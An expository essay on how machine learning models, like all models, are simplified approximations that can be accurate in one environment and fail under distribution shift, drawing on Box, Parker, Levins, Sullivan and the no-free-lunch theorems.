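# Machine learning models as simplified approximations: accuracy in one environment and failure in others

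## What a model is and what its environment is

A model is a simplified stand-in for some part of the world, used to answer particular questions about it. A miniature ship in a towing tank, the equations behind a weather forecast and the rule by which a bank scores loan applicants are all models. Machine learning produces learned models, which are functions from inputs to predictions, fitted to data. A learned model might take a photograph and predict the name of the animal in it, or take a patient's blood counts and estimate the probability of infection. Like every other model, it leaves out most of the world, and these omissions do harm only in some settings.

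A road map is a familiar example of a simplified model. It omits trees, slopes and the colour of the houses, and it shows motorways several times wider than their true scale. This doesn't hurt a driver, and adding all the missing detail would make the roads hard to pick out. But the same map is dangerous for a walker crossing a moor in fog, because it leaves out contour lines, bogs and cliffs.

The British statistician George Box gave the idea its best-known wording, "All models are wrong but some are useful", in a section heading of *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (1979). He illustrated it with the ideal gas law, PV = RT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas through a constant R. No real gas obeys the law exactly, but it is often a good approximation, and its form is informative because it comes from a physical picture of how gas molecules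 behave. Box asked whether such a model is "illuminating and useful" and saw no need to ask whether it is true.

Box made the remark while arguing for simple models. *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025), a post by the statistician Rick Wicklin for the software company SAS, traces the first half of the phrase to a 1976 paper in which Box also told scientists to be alert to what is "importantly wrong". The whole phrase dates from a conference talk in April 1978, and Box repeated it in a 1987 textbook written with Norman Draper. Today in Science History's *George E.P. Box quote* gives another line from that textbook, in which the practical question is how wrong a model has to be before it stops being useful.

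Box argued for simple models partly because a modeller can always find more to add. Suppose a modeller assumes that measurement errors follow the normal bell curve. A critic objects that real errors include more extreme values, so the modeller adds a parameter for that. The errors might also be lopsided, or each might depend on the one before, and every other assumption in the model is open to similar objections. Somebody has to decide which false assumptions to keep. Box offered a rough formula for that decision: the error in the result is about the size of the departure from the assumption, multiplied by the rate at which the result changes as the assumption fails. That rate can differ greatly between tests that make the same assumption. Bartlett's test, a standard test for comparing the variances of several groups, goes badly wrong when the errors are not normal, while the corresponding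 tests for comparing averages are hardly affected. Box pointed out that the size of the departure depends on where someone applies the model, not on the mathematics or the procedure.

### How a learned model is made

Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2026) begins with a teacher who wants to use a student's average homework grade to predict whether the student will pass the final exam. The teacher needs examples, and can use last year's students, whose homework grades and exam results are known. The teacher also needs a family of candidate functions. The simplest family contains one rule for every possible threshold, and each rule predicts a pass for grades above its threshold and a fail for grades below it. Finally, the teacher needs a measure of error, called a loss. The usual loss for yes-or-no predictions is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Fitting means searching the family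 for the rule with the lowest average loss on last year's students.

A teacher could also use the grades on five separate assignments, treat each student as a point in five-dimensional space, and look for the flat surface that best separates passes from fails. Or the teacher could find the past students whose grades were most like a new student's and predict the result that most of them got. Training a neural network also means choosing a function from a family, but the family is far larger, with one function for each setting of what may be billions of adjustable numbers. No computer can try them all, so training improves the settings in small steps.

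The choice of loss depends on who will use the model. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling the fire brigade unnecessarily costs 2,000 kroner. It pays to call whenever the chance of a fire exceeds about 1 in 1,500. In a house worth 10,000,000 kroner, that threshold falls to about 1 in 5,000. The two owners should therefore want alarms with different thresholds, even if their sensors detect the same smoke.

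The average that fitting makes small is the empirical error. For a model f, a set of n cases with inputs xᵢ and right answers yᵢ, and a loss ℓ, it is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The teacher can calculate this number, but it concerns students whose results are already in. What the teacher wants is the expected error, the average loss over all the cases that might come up:

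$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell(f(X),\, Y)\big]$$

Here X and Y are the input and the right answer for a case drawn at random from a fixed distribution, which describes how often each kind of case occurs. Nobody knows this distribution, so nobody can calculate R(f) directly.

The empirical error on the training examples is a poor substitute for the error on new examples, because the model was chosen for doing well on the training examples. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. If there are enough bad archers, one will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be picked. The extreme case is the rule that predicts a student's exam result by copying the result of the most similar past student. Its error on the training examples is zero because every student is most similar to themselves, and it would be zero even if homework had no bearing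 on the exam.

### What a held-out test estimates

The standard remedy is to keep some of the data out of the fitting and measure the error on those cases afterwards. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out three conditions which together justify reading the result of such a held-out test as an estimate of the expected error:

1. The test data are independent of the model.
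2. The test cases are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. This is the i.i.d. assumption, short for "independent and identically distributed".
3. There are enough test cases.

The third is the easiest to meet, because there is a formula for it. Hoeffding's inequality, which Seldin proves, implies that with n test cases and a loss of 0 or 1 the chance of the measured error rate being off by ε or more is at most

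$$2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

By this bound, 738 cases are enough to estimate the expected error to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, but estimating it to within one point takes 18,445. The precision needed depends on what someone wants to conclude from the estimate.

Held-out data can easily lose its independence when it is used to choose a model. Suppose the teacher measures a threshold rule on the held-out students, dislikes the result, trains a neural network, finds that it does better on the same students and adopts it. The network's score is now biased because those students helped to select it, even if they are still called a "test set". Seldin advises either keeping fresh data aside until the final evaluation or correcting for the bias. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that some reuse is tolerable, but it widens the error margins and so requires more test cases.

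The i.i.d. assumption is the troublesome one because, as Freiesleben and Zezulka observe, nobody can test it directly. It guides data collection and limits the population to which the estimate applies. Weaker versions may be enough, such as assuming a random sample from an actual population or, for data that arrive over time, constant statistical properties. But all of these versions assume that test cases and future cases come from the same source, and checking past data cannot establish that next year's cases will come from it.

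The usual practice of shuffling data before splitting them can hide the problem. Analysts have a good reason to shuffle, since the original order may be alphabetical or otherwise lopsided, but shuffling also spreads every period and source evenly over the training and test sets, so the test cases resemble the training cases. For product reviews ordered by date, Seldin suggests that one may prefer to keep the order, train on the earlier reviews and test on the later ones, which gives at least some idea of how much changes with time.

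### Adequate for whom, and for what

Expected error is a standard for predictions, and it leaves out much of what determines whether a model does its job. In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher of science Wendy Parker (2020) starts from Box's difficulty. If everyone knows that some of a model's assumptions are false, it makes little sense to ask whether observations confirm the model. Observations can instead confirm the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose. In her account, adequacy depends jointly on the target (the part of the world that the model represents), the user, the methodology, the background circumstances and the purpose.

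A model can fail through any of them. Parker mentions a physical teaching model so sensitive that nearby vibrations upset it. Another of her examples is a set of equations that are very accurate but so complicated that their users cannot find the explanation in them. Making those equations more realistic would hardly help. In a note she points to the biologist Richard Levins, who held that modellers trade precision, generality and realism against one another. In her third case, a simplification inside a computer model amplifies the usual errors in the starting data. The same model might predict well enough for someone who estimated those data differently.

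Parker then distinguishes two meanings of "adequate". A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. Suppose a climate scientist uses a model to determine whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, and reaches the correct answer. The model was adequate in that instance, even if the same procedure would often give wrong answers about other changes in the climate. A model is adequate for a type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose, and how likely they must be depends on what is at stake.

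Parker's main example is a computer model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level when a hurricane is near the coast. Its purpose is to predict whether the surge at particular places on the US coast will exceed set danger levels during a 48-hour forecast period. One correct forecast during a hurricane shows only that the model was adequate in that instance. A model that never predicted a dangerous surge would also be correct whenever the water stayed low. The developers want the model to be reliable, and to claim that it is, they have to specify the type of use. Here the users are forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who follow a particular method for generating predictions. The circumstances are the usual ones, in which the computers have power and the climate is "like today's". If the model is adequate for that type of use, those forecasters will very probably be right about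 the danger levels whenever they use it in that way and in those circumstances.

If a port authority runs the same code on sparser weather data, it changes the user and the method. An insurer that uses the code to estimate flood losses in 2080 also changes the purpose, and probably the climate. The forecasters' record covers neither use. The model may work well in both, but this has to be tested, and the insurer cannot wait until 2080 to check. Parker allows indirect tests where direct ones are impossible or unwelcome. For example, modellers should not cause a reactor breach to check a model of how radioactive material would spread, but they can test it on other substances in other locations. If those locations have simple terrain and the land around the reactor is more complex, success there is weak support for using the model at the reactor.

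Parker answers two objections to her account. The first is that it blames models for other people's failings, since a faithful model counts as inadequate if its users lack the skill to use it well. She replies that the model is inadequate only for those users, and that this is often what scientists need to know. The second, which she takes from the philosopher Joel Katzav, is that the standard is too demanding, because evaluators may never be able to tell whether a model is adequate for long-range climate prediction within stated margins of error. She suggests looking for an easier purpose that is still of interest, such as showing what could happen instead of what will, and otherwise accepting the uncertainty.

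That seems right, but the more exactly evaluators describe a type of use, the less evidence they will have from that type. Parker's real-world example is a model for comparing water policies in the Rhine delta through the rest of this century. Its builders checked its design, its speed and its fit to past observations, then declared it fit for purpose without explaining why those checks were enough.

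### Accuracy in an environment

A model's accuracy therefore means little unless we know the distribution of cases on which it was measured. The formula for expected error includes that distribution as the source of X and Y, but a score of 94% on its own does not show it. Parker's account adds the people and procedures around the model. A model's environment is the full set of conditions that produce its inputs and the right answers, including who uses the model and how. The training environment supplied the data for fitting, and the deployment environment is where people use the model. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of cases in training and the distribution in deployment, whether in the inputs, the answers or the relation between them.

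The error of the teacher's rule can rise sharply when more students copy. Suppose the rule misclassifies 4% of the students who do their own homework and 50% of those who copy it. Last year 5% of the class copied, so the expected error was 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 50%, or 6.3%. This year a website offers the solutions and 40% copy. The expected error is now 0.60 × 4% + 0.40 × 50%, or 22.4%, even though the threshold is the same and there was nothing wrong with last year's test.

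## The trade-off between generality, realism and precision

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) argued that nobody can build a manageable model that is as general, as realistic and as precise as possible all at once. Roughly, a general model applies to many systems, a realistic one captures the processes at work in them, and a precise one gives exact predictions. Levins was writing about biology, but the teacher whose rule failed when copying spread might face the same problem if they tried to build one model for every class in every year by adding details such as how much each student copies, who helps them at home and how hard this year's exam is.

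Population geneticists at the time followed gene frequencies in a single species and usually assumed a constant environment. Ecologists followed many species in changing environments but treated all members of a species as genetically alike, which left out evolution. Levins saw growing evidence that populations evolve on a similar timescale to changes in their numbers, so biologists would have to account for both.

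He imagined a model that matched this complexity one-to-one, with perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of parameters, and gave three reasons why it would be useless. There would be too many parameters to measure, and many would take a lifetime each. The equations would have no exact solution, and even a good computer could not handle them. Even if somebody did solve them, the answer would combine the parameters in such a complicated way that it "would have no meaning for us".

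Biologists therefore have to simplify, and which simplifications are acceptable depends on the question they are asking. Haldane, Fisher and Wright, the founders of population genetics, knew that environments change, but they assumed a constant one because they wanted to find out whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effect will be somewhere between the effects of those two constant values, so including the variation would have complicated their models without helping to answer their question. Biologists who ask how species cope with a changing environment cannot make the same assumption, which fits Parker's account of adequacy for purpose.

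### Three strategies

Levins described three approaches that biologists were taking, each of which gave up one of the three qualities.

C. S. Holling, who studied small mammals that prey on sawflies, gave up generality, as did Kenneth Watt and many fishery biologists. They kept only the parameters that mattered for the short-term behaviour of their organism, measured these fairly accurately and used a computer to get numerical predictions. The predictions were testable, but only for those particular situations.

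Biologists who came from physics tended to give up realism. E. H. Kerner and Egbert Leigh worked with the Volterra equations for predators and prey, which are very general and give exact results but leave out time lags, the animals' physiological state and the effect of crowding on a species' own growth. Users of the equations hoped that these omissions would be as harmless as ignoring friction often is in mechanics, because many of the errors would cancel and small departures from reality would change the conclusions only slightly. By Box's rough formula, the hope about small departures is justified only if the result changes slowly as the assumption fails.

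Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They assumed only that one quantity rises with another, or that a curve bends a certain way, without choosing a particular equation, and they often reasoned from graphs. Their predictions were comparisons, for example that some quantity will be greater in tropical species than in temperate ones.

### Several models in place of one

Even these flexible models contain artificial assumptions, and it can be hard to tell whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins observed that people know a road map under a microscope would show only the fibres of the paper, but that it is less obvious when somebody is looking too closely at a mathematical model. He proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the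 intersection of independent lies", and he called a result a robust theorem if the different models led to similar results.

His example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they can live in a wide range of conditions, and tend to contain several distinct forms. The first of his three models has two habitats. Each form of the species has a best environment and does worse the further conditions are from it. If conditions vary over time by more than a single form can tolerate, a mixed population does best. In the second model, the species divides a fixed total of fitness across a continuous range of environments. The best division is in proportion to how often each environment occurs, so a more variable environment produces a broader niche. Neither model includes genetics, so the third follows a single gene with two variants. Enough uncertainty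 favours a mixture in this model too.

Levins also gave an example of a theorem that was not robust. It starts from the logistic equation, which describes growth that slows as a population fills its environment:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{r\,x\,(K - x)}{K}$$

Here x is the population size, K is the number the environment can support, and r is the growth rate when there is plenty of room. Biologists could derive from this equation that a higher r leads to a smaller average population, and Leigh found the same in a system of many predators and prey. But both results depend on the fact that a high r also makes an overgrown population crash faster, a side effect nobody intended when defining r. One extra term can reverse the conclusion. If outside predators remove animals at a rate p, the equation gains a term −px and the population settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r.

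Weisberg (2006), in *Forty years of 'the strategy'*, reads the whole article as, at its core, a justification for using multiple idealised models. The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober were less convinced. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that if every model in a set is false, their agreement does not make the conclusion true. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that each model is partly true. It combines a common core C with a variable part V, which the modeller adds for convenience or because it may hold in some cases. If every combination implies the result R, then

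$$C \wedge (V_1 \vee V_2 \vee \dots \vee V_n) \Rightarrow R$$

and if the variable parts cover all the admissible alternatives, C alone implies R. In practice they rarely do, so the strength of the argument depends on how widely they range. Observation is still necessary, both for choosing the core and for testing what follows from it.

This limits what agreement between learned models can establish. Ten neural networks trained on the same photographs may give the same answer because of a peculiarity in the photographs. The networks start with different parameter values and may differ in design, but the training data are part of their common core.

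### Whether the qualities really conflict

Levins had never defined his three qualities exactly. In the definitions of Orzack and Sober, a model is more general than another if it applies to more real-world systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more independent variables known to have an effect. It is precise if it predicts a single value for each output. They argued that all three can improve together when one model is a special case of another. For a population of size N, compare

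$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{dN}{dt} = rN + \alpha N^2$$

The second equation adds an effect of crowding. They counted it as the more general of the two because setting α to zero gives the first equation. It is also more realistic, since crowding affects real populations, and it gives exact predictions once r and α have values, so it seems to gain generality and realism without losing precision.

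Levins accepted this as mathematics but not as biology. A biologist who adds a factor to a model has to look for it and think about it, and may have to exclude it by experiment. Zero is also a special value of α. With r = 0.03 and α = 0, a population grows without limit, but if α is −0.00001 it levels off at 3,000. Biologists test whether α differs significantly from zero, rather than from a value such as −0.017, because they want to know which of these two kinds of population they have.

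A large neural network can often reproduce a smaller one if its surplus weights (the numbers adjusted during training) are zero, so the family of larger networks is in principle more general. But training on a limited set of examples may not set those weights to zero.

Levins also rejected the idea that the number of variables in a model measures its realism. A model can realistically represent the nutrients plants need as one variable. If a modeller replaces that variable with zinc and magnesium, the model gains a variable but becomes less realistic, because a model at that level of detail should also include nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. Adding variables can also reduce precision, since some are hard to measure and complicated models are often more sensitive to errors in their parameters. Levins remarked that the very large models of epidemics and the world economy had not been noticeably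 more precise than simpler ones.

Levins replied mainly that he had written about model building, and that Orzack and Sober had turned this into a classification of finished models. He had claimed that generality, realism and precision cannot all be at their maximum, which still allows them to increase together for a while. He asked readers to picture the models available at a given time as points in a region, with two of the qualities as axes. Almost any change to a poor model near the origin improves both qualities. Joint improvements become smaller as the model approaches the boundary, and on the boundary itself one quality can increase only if the other decreases. So an example in which everything improves at once shows only that the model had not yet reached the boundary. The exception would be a rectangular region, where both qualities reach their maximum at the far corner. Levins thought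 that anyone who believed population biology was like this should have to prove it.

Odenbaugh (2002), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs and Theoretical Population Biology*, defended the trade-off along similar lines. In his view, it concerns the pragmatic side of model building, where people with severe limitations try to understand complex systems. Orzack and Sober's counterexamples concern only the formal properties of models. This is a good answer to the counterexamples, but it makes the trade-off less permanent, because if it comes from modellers' limitations, better instruments and faster computers will let them combine more generality, realism and precision in one model.

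John Matthewson and Michael Weisberg argued in 2009 that precision and generality conflict for logical reasons too. They distinguished strict trade-offs, in which more of one quality always means less of the other, from weaker kinds in which the two cannot increase together or cannot both reach their maximum. Suppose that five fish populations grow by 1.2%, 2.4%, 3.0%, 3.1% and 4.6% a year. The statement "growth is between 1% and 5%" is true of all five, while "growth is 3.0%" is true of only one. Narrowing the range to between 1.1% and 4.7% still includes all five, but no narrowing can add a population. As precision rises, generality across actual systems can therefore stay the same or fall, but generality across possible systems has to fall, because every narrowing excludes growth rates that some population might have had.

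No computer can remove this conflict, but a modeller can avoid it by using more information about each case. A model that calculates growth from the food supply could give an exact and correct figure for each of the five fish populations, but it would add the assumption that the relation between food and growth is the same in all five environments.

### Two meanings of "general"

In *What are General Models About?*, Elliott-Graves distinguishes two uses of models that philosophers often call general. Scientists can apply a model to many actual systems, or they can use it to study what might underlie a phenomenon without applying it to any particular case. Elliott-Graves calls the second use generic.

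Scientists have used the logistic equation in the first way from the beginning. Its early advocates, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, fitted it to the human populations of New York, New Jersey and Connecticut and to fruit flies in a laboratory. Its success led Pearl to claim it was a general law of population growth.

The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is generic and is not based on any city. Agents of two colours occupy squares on a board, and each moves if less than a modest share of its neighbours, say 30%, have its own colour. The board soon separates into blocks of one colour, although no agent's rule requires this. The model is useful because it shows how mild preferences could produce segregation.

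A model can apply widely without applying well. The exponential equation, dN/dt = rN, applies to every population because every population has a growth rate, but it applies well only to laboratory bacteria during one phase of their growth. To cover more systems, scientists leave out whatever is peculiar to each, and in ecology these peculiarities are often real causes of a system's behavior. Leaving them out does less harm in parts of physics and chemistry, where systems are more alike in the respects that matter.

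A generic model also does not necessarily explain actual cases. In a 2013 book, Weisberg set the output of Schelling's model beside a map of Philadelphia. In both, 75% of neighbours were of the same race. Elliott-Graves objects that this match does not establish that Schelling's mechanism segregated Philadelphia, because other explanations are well documented, including government policies that deliberately separated the races. The match is even weaker evidence because quite different preferences can produce the same pattern in the model. Ryan Muldoon and colleagues found in 2012 that segregation could emerge even when agents preferred neighbours unlike themselves. The pattern therefore reveals little about the agents' preferences, and even less about those of Philadelphia's residents.

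### Limits set by the available data

Rice (2025), in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building*, returns to the first obstacle on Levins's list, that nobody could measure all the parameters. The later debate was mostly about how models represent their targets, and little of it was about the data and tools available to modellers. Rice argues that limits on these resources cause a separate trade-off. Modellers want a model they can build from the available experiments and test against them, but they also want to use it in a wide range of contexts. Pursuing one aim tends to make the other harder, though not impossible, to achieve, and the best balance depends on the case.

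Suppose that one hospital records every patient's blood pressure once a minute, and most others record it a few times a day. Researchers can use the minute-by-minute readings to build a detailed model and test it thoroughly, but only where those readings exist. If they use only a few readings a day, every hospital can run the model, but most of the first hospital's data goes unused. The other hospitals could resolve this conflict by buying monitors, whereas no equipment could make "3.0%" true of all five fish populations.

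### Where learned models fall

A learned model seems to give up generality for precision, as Holling's sawfly model and the fishery models do. It gives a definite prediction for each case, but its developers fit it to data from one environment and test it on held-out data from that same environment.

A machine learning model also avoids two of the three obstacles Levins saw in a one-to-one model. Nobody has to measure the parameters one by one, because training sets them, and nobody has to solve equations for the whole system, because training only has to find settings with a low error. The third obstacle remains, because a network with billions of weights is at least as hard to interpret as the formulas Levins feared.

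Users of a learned model can also trade precision for generality. Suppose a model estimates three patients' risks of infection at 2%, 5% and 10%, and these estimates are right in the hospital where its developers trained it. In a second hospital, where patients are sicker, those with the same readings have risks of 4%, 10% and 20%. Every estimate is now half the true risk, but the order is still correct. Doctors who only want to know whom to see first can use the model in both hospitals. This is close to Levins's strategy of predicting comparisons, and it works as long as the new environment does not change the order of the risks.

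Realism is the hardest of the three qualities to apply to machine learning models. The parameters in a fishery model represent things that biologists can measure in fish, but a single weight in a neural network usually represents nothing in particular. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that learned models in science work much like highly idealised toy models. Scientists learn from Schelling's model of residential segregation, a standard example, even though it assumes that moving is free, no institution discriminates, and people care only about who their neighbours are.

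Sullivan finds similar distortions throughout machine learning. The simplest neural networks start by treating their inputs as independent, although the signs of a disease rarely are. A well-known model for detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, takes in photographs reduced to 299 by 299 pixels and processes them as grids of colour values, which look very little like a mole on somebody's skin. If a model had to resemble its target to represent it, this model could not represent its target.

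Sullivan offers two answers. The first draws on the philosopher James Nguyen, who holds that a model represents something if its users have a key that turns facts about the model into true claims about the world. A colour-inverted photograph of Barack Obama is as informative as an ordinary one to someone who knows about the inversion. Sullivan accepts that the right key for a learned model may be unknown. Her second answer does not rely on representation. A toy model can show how something might happen, and scientists then need evidence from outside the model to establish whether it does. On either view, a lack of resemblance is not in itself a defect. Sullivan proposes asking which idealisations fail, and she includes among them the use of a model on data unlike its training and test data.

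The comparison between Schelling's model and neural networks has limits. Schelling's model is simple enough to work through by hand, but people usually need a second, simplified model to explain what a neural network has done. Sullivan is also writing about scientific understanding, for which a possible explanation can be useful, whereas a patient with a suspicious mole needs a correct diagnosis.

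Still, she seems right that resemblance is a poor test of a learned model. Even Levins came to hold that the same model can be realistic for one question and unrealistic for another, so nobody can rank models by realism alone. Shrinking the photographs may not harm the melanoma model's accuracy if the smaller versions keep the signs of cancer. The model could do worse with photographs from a clinic that uses a different camera, even if they were sharper and more realistic, because they might lack something the model had learned to rely on.

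## Why learning needs assumptions about the environment

Many functions fit the melanoma model's training photographs equally well but give different answers for new ones, so the photographs alone could not prevent the model from failing at a new clinic. A learning method must choose between such functions, and the assumptions behind its choice are its inductive bias. For example, last year's exam results may be compatible with two different rules. The rule that copies the result of the most similar past student assumes that students with similar homework grades get similar results, while a threshold rule assumes that a single grade separates fails from passes.

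The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about how learning methods would perform if every possible environment counted equally.

### Two unseen cases

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds of bowl. Suppose that these three features determine whether a bowl is tasty, and that somebody has tried six of the eight kinds and disliked them all. Each of the other two kinds may be tasty or not, so there are four possible pairs of right answers. The table gives the share of correct answers for two predictions.

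| Right answers for the two untried kinds | Prediction: neither is tasty | Prediction: both are tasty |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 1 | 0 |
| Only the hot, bright one is tasty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only the hot, dull one is tasty | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both are tasty | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Predicting that exactly one of the two remaining bowls is tasty also gives an average of one half. Predicting that neither is tasty continues the pattern of the first six bowls, while predicting that both are reverses it. But all four pairs of answers are consistent with those six bowls, so they give no reason to prefer either prediction.

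The same thing happens with more cases. Ten unseen yes-or-no cases have 1,024 possible sets of right answers. Any fixed prediction gets all ten right in one of these sets, all ten wrong in another, and exactly five right in 252 of them. The average is again one half. In general, for any learning method A and any training sample S that leaves some cases out,

$$\mathbb{E}_{f^* \sim\, \mathcal{U}}\big[L_{\text{unseen}}(A(S))\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

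Here A(S) is the model that the method produces from the sample, and L is the share of cases outside the sample that the model gets wrong. The true assignment of answers, f\*, is drawn from the uniform distribution 𝒰, so every possible assignment is equally likely. The result holds for yes-or-no predictions with a loss of 0 or 1. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published versions that also cover cases where the same input can have different right answers.

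The result depends heavily on weighting the four rows equally. Suppose instead that "neither is tasty" has probability 1/2 and each of the other three rows has probability 1/6. Predicting "neither" then has an expected score of 2/3, and predicting "both" has an expected score of 1/3. Extrapolation works in this environment, but we cannot tell from the six bowls whether we are in it.

### Whether all learning methods are equally justified

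Wolpert took the theorems to mean that all learning methods are equivalent on average, so nobody can formally justify one over another without an assumption about the problems it will face. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines two scientists with the same list of methods. One uses cross-validation. She fits each method to part of the data, measures its error on the rest, repeats this with different parts, and adopts the method with the lowest error. The other runs the same tests but adopts the method with the highest error. Both procedures turn data into predictions, so both are learning methods and the theorems apply to them. The two scientists therefore have the same average error across all possible problems.

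Wolpert accepts that it is hard to construct a problem on which the contrary scientist wins, and that no real scientist would imitate her. He doesn't believe that the world is uniformly random, but uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing methods. A method's actual performance, he argues, depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on. Still, he doesn't think it is enough to reply that real problems are not uniformly distributed, since many non-uniform distributions would favour the contrary scientist.

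Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the averaging itself. They cite Rao and colleagues, who pointed out in 1995 that a uniform distribution describes a universe in which we can learn nothing about unseen cases from the ones we have seen. Every method therefore does as badly as guessing there. Wolpert had argued that anyone who uses a method must show that the real distribution favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has to justify the uniform distribution if he wants to call all methods equivalent. They add that it is unclear what a probability distribution over possible learning problems would describe.

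They seem right about this, but their objection doesn't apply to a weaker theorem, which doesn't average over problems and so doesn't need a uniform distribution over them. According to this theorem, every method that works from data alone does badly on some problem that another method does well on, so no such method succeeds everywhere. In a version from a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, the failing method has an expected error above one quarter even after a sample as large as half of all possible inputs, while the other method makes no errors.

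Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply is that many standard methods don't work from data alone. They need a second input, which is the family of candidate functions, such as the teacher's threshold rules. (Sterkenburg and Grünwald call this family the "model".) A method of this kind can have a justification relative to the family that somebody gives it. If F is a finite family and f̂ is the function in it with the fewest errors on n training cases, then

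$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\hat f)\big] - \min_{f \in F} R(f) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln |F|}{2n}}$$

where R is the expected error and |F| is the number of functions in the family. With 1,000 possible thresholds and 1,000 past students, the teacher's chosen rule will on average be at most 5.9 percentage points worse than the best threshold. With a million candidate rules the limit rises only to 8.3 points. A contrary teacher who picked the rule with the most errors would, by the same mathematics, get close to the worst rule in the family. So for anyone who has settled on a family, there is a good reason to choose the rule with the fewest errors.

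Even with this guarantee, if the best threshold misclassifies 45% of students, the teacher's rule will be about that bad. The guarantee also depends on the i.i.d. assumption, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald note cannot be relaxed very far. Once a website offers the homework solutions and more students copy, the bound no longer applies to the rule's performance.

Wolpert has a different complaint about such guarantees. They hold the true relation between inputs and answers fixed and average over the samples it might produce, whereas the teacher has one sample and doesn't know the relation. They also count errors on cases already in the sample. Wolpert argues that nobody can use such guarantees to draw a conclusion about unseen cases from the sample in hand without assuming that some relations are more likely than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that counting errors with or without the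 sampled cases often gives almost the same result in practice. This answer is incomplete, but that does not damage Sterkenburg and Grünwald's case much, since they already accept that somebody has to supply an assumption.

The dispute resembles an older one about induction. David Hume argued that every inference from past to future relies on the uniformity of nature, and that nobody can support this principle without making another such inference. Sober, the philosopher who criticised Levins, thought Hume had confused two claims. Even if every inference needs some assumption, it does not follow that they all need the same one. On this view, the teacher only has to believe that some homework grade separates passes from fails fairly well at this school, not that the universe is orderly. That belief is much easier to check and argue about, but it still needs evidence, which will depend on further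 assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore do not claim to have solved Hume's problem.

Their reply fits a teacher with a list of thresholds better than it fits a neural network. They acknowledge that the method is harder to separate from the family in deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. Such a network can represent so many functions that choosing the family excludes very little, so much of the inductive bias must come from elsewhere.

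### What real problems have in common

Another reply is that the problems people want to solve resemble one another. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that these problems share a kind of simplicity, and that neural networks are biased towards the same kind. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that produces the data. A very short program can print a million zeros, but there is usually no program for printing the results of a million coin tosses that is much shorter than the list itself.

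Almost all possible data are like the coin tosses. Among strings of n binary digits, the share that some program could shorten by k digits or more is at most

$$2^{\,1-k}$$

For a saving of just 20 digits, this is about 1 in 524,000. Almost all the problems in a uniform average over all problems therefore have no pattern to find.

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether the answers in real datasets are random. They trained neural networks on tables of data and on collections of small photographs, then used each network's predictions to encode the right answers in fewer digits. They included the digits needed to store the network, because a large network could otherwise memorise the answers. For most of the datasets, the total was well below the length of a plain list of answers, which would be extremely unlikely if the answers were random.

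In another experiment, they used a convolutional network, which is designed for images and treats neighbouring pixels as related. They trained it on tables of data, on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, by turning each row into an image with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in these images had no special relation, but the network still predicted well on new rows. An upper limit on its error, calculated from its compressed size, the number of training rows and its error on them, accounted for most of this success.

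The formula (2 + i) × i generates the number sequence 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on as i counts up from zero. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gave exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, and its larger versions showed this pattern more strongly. GPT-2, a smaller language model, produced simple repetitive sequences far more often than chance would, even with random weights and no training. Part of this bias toward simple sequences must therefore come from the design of the network.

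If this is right, a developer may not need a different inductive bias for every problem. Goldblum and colleagues recommend a very flexible family of models with a mild penalty for complexity, rather than a small family that excludes complex functions. They combined a small image network, which did better on small datasets, with a large one, which did better on a big dataset, and penalised reliance on the large one. The combination matched the better network in both settings.

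Earlier work of this kind assumed that short programs are more likely to describe the world. Wolpert had already replied that this assumption is only a choice of one distribution over problems, which the theorems allow. Goldblum and colleagues go further by offering evidence for the choice. But their evidence comes from existing datasets, and people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern, so it may overstate how simple the next problem will be.

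Their conclusion is also about learning methods, and they treat the performance of a trained model on inputs from a different distribution as a separate question. The same network design may be able to learn to detect melanoma from one clinic's photographs and to predict flight delays from an airline's records. This is part of the case for large general-purpose models, and a reason to expect the design to do well when trained at a second clinic. But the model trained at the first clinic could still fail at the second. A preference for simple functions may not help, because a peculiarity of the first clinic's photographs could be the simplest way to tell its cancers from its harmless moles.

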